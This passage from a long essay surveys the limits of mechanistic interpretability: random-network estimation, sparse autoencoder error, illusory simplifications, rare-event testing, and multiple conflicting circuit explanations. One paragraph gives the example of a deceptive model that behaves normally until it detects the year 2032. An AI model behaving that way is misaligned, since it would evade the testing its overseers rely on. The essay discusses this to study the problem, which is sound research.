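ARC's results so far are mostly about random networks. In 2025 it reported an algorithm that matched sampling on a geometric problem with randomly chosen planes, and partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random, untrained weights without running it on any input.

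A single neuron shows how this is possible. If the neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after the ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. We can calculate this from the curve, whereas an estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. ARC's algorithm does a more elaborate version of this calculation layer by layer. It tracks the means, variances, correlations between neurons and some of the more complicated relationships, and drops the rest.

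In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the operations. They did even better on rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about an event with a probability far below 1/N, but with a similar number of operations the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC hadn't optimised the code for hardware.

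This is good evidence that one can sometimes safely ignore structureless noise without proving that it is harmless. But a random network is the easiest case for the method, because it has no learned structure to miss. ARC says its algorithm doesn't carry over to trained networks, where particular relationships it now drops can become important. The algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to keep.

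ARC's experience suggests that this will be hard. Its *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, offered as test cases for full understanding. ARC doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding them. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

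For large language models, researchers have neither proofs nor reliable heuristic estimates, but they can measure how much a description leaves out. What a sparse autoencoder leaves out is its reconstruction error, which is easy to measure. An error that is small by the usual measure can still be a large vector. If the autoencoder accounts for 90 percent of an activation's squared length, and the error is at right angles to the reconstruction, the error is about 32 percent as long as the activation.

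Leaving things out can also make the model much worse. When OpenAI replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. A complete account of the model would have to replace many layers.

The error doesn't seem to be structureless noise, so we have less reason to treat it like the leftovers in the attention scores. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) used a linear function of the original activation to predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of the variation in its length. Larger autoencoders had trouble with mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones. Some of the error probably consists of features that the autoencoder hasn't learned, and some may come from the way autoencoders work. Both the predictable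 and the unpredictable parts made the model's predictions worse.

Wes Gurnee compared the error with noise more directly in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024). He replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their reconstructions, and then with random vectors equally far from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random vectors did, so treating the error as random underestimates its effect.

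An incomplete set of features can still be useful. For example, a researcher can find and use a feature for German text, whatever else the autoencoder has missed. Attribution graphs include the missing part as error nodes, so the omission is at least visible. But enumerative safety needs a complete list of features. The missing part is large and partly predictable, and leaving it out harms the model's output more than adding noise of the same size.

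### Descriptions that fail on new inputs

A description of a network can have low reconstruction error on ordinary text and still be wrong about what the network would do on other inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several findings that plausible explanations can mislead. One is from *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), in which Friedman and colleagues simplified trained transformers and tested whether the simplified versions still behaved like the originals.

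The tasks included completing computer code and completing strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The researchers simplified the networks' internal vectors in standard ways, such as keeping only the directions in which they varied most, or sorting them into clusters and replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster. They compared the simplified and original networks on data like the training data and on data that differed systematically, such as brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

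The simplified versions consistently matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on new data. On the new data, the original sometimes succeeded where the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. Cases where the simplified version does better are easy to overlook, because its right answers make it look like a good description of the network. Someone who relied on it would expect the network to handle inputs on which it fails.

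Suppose a network has one direction that matters only when brackets are nested more than ten deep, and no training example goes beyond ten. The direction hardly varies on the training data, so a method that keeps the directions with the most variation drops it and loses no accuracy on that data. The omission affects the answer only for strings nested more than ten deep.

An omission can matter even when the inputs aren't unusual. Most of the vision circuits that Hadad and colleagues checked only on sample images could fail after tiny changes to those images.

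### Averages and guarantees

Whether we can ignore an omission depends on the claim we want to make. If the claim is about average performance on a known kind of input, we can measure the error an omission causes by running the network and the simplified version on 10,000 random examples and comparing their outputs. If they disagree on two percent, the simplified version will be wrong on about two percent of inputs of that kind, to within a fraction of a percentage point. An omitted part that matters once in a million inputs will make no visible difference in this test, which is acceptable when the claim is only about average performance.

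An omitted part that matters on only about one input in a million could still decide whether a model never does something. A model that handles a billion requests a day would receive about 1,000 such inputs daily. If 10,000 tests turn up no failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that failures happen on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the tested kind. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, we would need about three billion tests without a failure.

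Even that assumes that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The probability of failure might be too small to measure in tests before then and close to one afterwards, although the network has not changed. Averaging over today's inputs is no way to assess such a risk, and a description that reproduces today's behaviour perfectly could leave out the part of the network that recognises the date.

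The proofs for the largest-of-four networks divide the inputs into groups and show that the network gets certain inputs right, however often they occur. A guarantee of 95.3 percent therefore leaves 4.7 percent of inputs unproven, rather than giving every input a 4.7 percent chance of failure. On average, about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs remain in doubt, and we could simply run the network on those. Combined with the proof, this would find every mistake with about a twentieth of the work of brute force. For a language model, the remainder would be far too large to check this way, since five percent of GPT-2 Small's possible ten-token prompts is still about 5 × 10⁴⁵.

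## Is the short description the only one that fits?

Even when a short description is easy to find and leaves out nothing important, a quite different one may fit the network just as well. Researchers can sometimes decide between them with a better-chosen test, as they did for the network that adds three digits. The choice is harder when several descriptions pass every test they run, because the results then don't show which one the network follows.

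Suppose two circuits share few components, but each reproduces the way a model refuses harmful requests. A developer who studies only one might edit it and find that the model behaves as before, or monitor it and miss a change in the other.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one setting of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues apply the term to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They point out that researchers routinely write about discovering "the circuit" for a behaviour, implicitly assuming that there is only one. Several explanations are harmless if they answer different questions or differ only in detail. By their definition, two explanations conflict if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but give different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

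### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues counted such conflicts in a network small enough that they could try every circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. One neuron can allow several readings. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count everything above 0.3 as "true", the neuron computes OR, but if we set the threshold at 0.7, it computes AND. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

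They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for places in the network that matched them. The first algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one is 0, and outputs 1 if both are true. The second checks for "A without B" and "B without A", and outputs 1 if either is true. The intermediate values for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ in the first algorithm but are identical in the second. Yet both algorithms matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent, in a total of 159 ways.

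The totals probably overstate the disagreement, because a perfect circuit can stay perfect when we add a connection it doesn't need, and both versions are then counted. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas fitted perfectly, but two of the four used the same neurons and only swapped true and false. Some of the conflict was still real, because for both of those formulas, either of two neurons could hold the value of "A or B". More generally, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that perfect agreement under interventions doesn't tell us where the network represents each variable.

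Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit, an obvious way to break ties, didn't single out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for candidate algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. These counts are too low because the search covered only the sparser circuits.

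However, the number of explanations fell when one network had to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has to do far more, and nobody knows which difference affects the number of explanations more.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a somewhat larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 that worked in its last few layers alone. Joining any of these to the untouched earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network.

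### Matching any algorithm to any network

These searches matched each variable to particular neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is more flexible, since it can rotate the activations first, but a rotation is still a fairly simple alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five conditions:

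1. One could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
2. Every input produces a different hidden state at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

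None of these conditions describes how the network works. They are fairly mild, although the second and third may fail in some networks.

Roughly, the argument is that each input has its own hidden state, so the map can rewrite that state in two parts, one for the value of the algorithm's variable and one that identifies the input. Swapping in the variable's value from another input usually gives a combination that no real input produces. The map can translate this combination back into any unused hidden state, so we can choose one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, which produces the match. If the swap changes nothing, the map returns the original state and the network gives its usual answer, so the argument works only if that answer is right.

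The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the chosen state into an output. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

They tested this with maps made from reversible neural networks. In one task, a small network received four items and had to output whether the first pair and the last pair either both matched or both differed. With rotations, the IIA for the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found. With the more powerful maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop alone doesn't show that the network has finished with the intermediate variables by the third layer. Even on a network with random, untrained weights, the most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80 percent.

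Sutter and colleagues got more striking results on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for the indirect-object task has a single variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet they found maps with an IIA of 100 percent for untrained models of every size, which can't do the task. The largest model began to get the answers right at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every step they checked, including the start.

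For one algorithm, which copies the first item and then works out the answer, IIA stayed at around 50 percent in the item-matching network even with the powerful maps. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough.

### The dilemma

The theorem doesn't apply if the maps are restricted to rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA with a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as we would hope from a good test. But the restriction relies on networks storing their variables along straight directions, which they don't always do.

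Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained in 2024 to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction identified the symbol and whose length identified its position in the sequence. If the same symbol came up twice, both copies lay along one line, so a rotation couldn't separate them. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss a variable that the network uses.

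The non-linear representation dilemma is that allowing only linear maps can exclude real mechanisms, while allowing any map excludes nothing, and there is no agreed limit in between. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers proposed several ways to measure or limit a probe's complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the question.

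Allowing only linear maps may exclude little in practice. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has shown that a causal variable is stored non-linearly. This is some evidence, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which wouldn't find such a variable.

### Restricting the maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also produce false matches, so allowing only linear maps is not a reliable answer to the dilemma.

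Their main example is a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A model following this rule would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Real language models don't do this, but they do represent gender, and they have directions that control whether the next verb is singular or plural.

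An example with two numbers shows how a linear map can connect gender to the choice of verb. Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and let the model write "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. For both "The man" and "The woman", n is −1. Suppose we describe the activation by g and n − g instead of g and n. For "The man" this gives −1 and 0. If we replace the first number with its value for "The woman", we get 1 and 0, which translates back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the model now writes "are". Changing the gender changed the verb only because the map connects them, since the network never uses gender to choose the verb.

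Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that one exists whenever some direction separates the inputs well enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are at right angles. They also proved a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

The search for parasite features in real models used a rotation followed by a linear change to just two dimensions, a method only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. In Pythia-1B, this method found a match for the absurd rule about gender and verbs, and swaps had a strong effect on new sentences too.

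A second example is more worrying because it involves a feature that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, gets over 99 percent of two-digit additions right. It might add as people do, carrying a one when the last digits add up to more than 9. If so, taking "no carry" from 18 + 11 and inserting it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that gave high accuracy.

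Two further tests suggest that the model doesn't use it. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 percent on average. Backup components could hide the damage, as in the indirect-object circuit, so this isn't conclusive.

They also moved activations to every part of the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry variable, additions with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed when activations moved along the other.

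Restricting the maps still helps. Plain rotations did much worse than the slightly more flexible maps on both false features, so a researcher who allowed only rotations would have been less likely to accept those features. But even with restricted maps, a high IIA isn't enough to show that a feature is real, and each further restriction makes it easier to miss a real variable.

### Asking only for prediction and control

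Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. We use explanations to predict what a network will do and to change it, so any explanation that lets us do both is good enough. Wu and colleagues, who studied Alpaca, gave a version of this reply earlier, when Makelov and colleagues argued that DAS can work by activating normally dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues answered in part that DAS explanations still allow prediction and manipulation.

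Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem in a similar way. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such claim explains much. One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs of items. It computes whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses the result, because the final answer is computed directly from all four items. Under a complicated translation, this circuit still implements the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. But to change the algorithm's result for the first pair, we have to rewire the circuit instead of just setting a value in it.

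They want an explanation to predict what the network will do in untested cases. If a child really compares two shapes, compares two faces, and then compares the answers, she should also be able to do the task with arrows instead of faces, as long as she can tell up from down. An arbitrary translation gives no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows.

There is good evidence that new cases expose overfitted maps. When Sutter and colleagues (2025) trained a powerful map on one set of names and tested it on others, its IIA on the indirect-object task was low. The accidental matches that Wu and colleagues found in an untrained network also failed on new versions of their question. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

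Parasite features are a harder test for this reply, because they work on new inputs of the same kind. Someone who wants to change Llama's answer from 91 to 81 can do it with the false carry variable. But someone who deletes that variable to stop the model from carrying will find that the model still adds almost perfectly. One kind of control doesn't guarantee another, so anyone who appeals to "prediction and control" has to specify which predictions and what kind of control. Even if it isn't unique, a description that passes swaps, deletions and new inputs is much safer to use than one that has passed only swaps.

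### The dispute over group operations

Researchers have proposed conflicting algorithms for networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as turns of a clock hand or rearrangements of five objects. For rearrangements of five objects, the network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that results from doing both. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

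Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the account of modular addition as rotation. A rotation is one kind of matrix, and mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ to each element of any finite group so that multiplying the matrices combines the elements. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its inputs a and b and gives each possible answer c the logit

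$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The logit is highest when c is the right answer.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and described a different algorithm. They found neurons that sort the rearrangements into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place. If one rearrangement moves the first object to second place, and the next moves whatever is in second place to third, together they move the first object to third. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer without any matrix multiplication.

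In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third account that explains both. The network's weights come from a small set of vectors, and the group's matrices only rearrange the vectors within this set. The matrices in the earlier account are therefore present in the network. The cosets are present too, because sorting the rearrangements by where they send one of the vectors divides them into cosets.

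To compare the explanations, they turned them into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. For networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, the proof based on the third explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks and was about three times as fast as brute force. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

Comparing the guarantees that can be proved from each explanation is a better way to choose between them than asking which one sounds right, because a proof has to cover every input and use the real weights. But a weak guarantee may mean that an explanation is incomplete rather than false, and most of the networks didn't reach 95 percent even with the new explanation. The method also doesn't rule out a fourth explanation with an equally good guarantee.

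### Taking the whole set as the answer

A third reply, suggested by the group dispute, is to look for what the rival descriptions have in common. Physicists already do this in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions start from different quantities but give identical predictions, so nobody has to choose between them. On this view, the right answer to "which algorithm does the network use?" is the whole set of equivalent descriptions.

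This works well when we can translate between the descriptions. The two XOR formulas that exchange true and false are one description in two notations, so they shouldn't count as rivals. It works less well for the algorithms that differ in whether their intermediate values distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1). We could say of both that the network computes XOR by combining simpler gates, but we knew nearly that much before looking inside. A list of 45,000 readings isn't a short description, so someone would still have to find a short statement of what they share.

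The set also depends on what we count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva report that their definition of equivalence gives pathological results if we talk about algorithms in the abstract, so they fix a level of detail first. The level matters because XOR networks that are all the same at a coarse enough level are almost all different at a fine enough one.

Their test for a shared interpretation doesn't require writing the set down, but it relies on altering only components outside the circuit. When a network has 85 perfect circuits, a component outside one may well be inside another, so which alterations count as harmless depends on which circuit the researcher happened to find.
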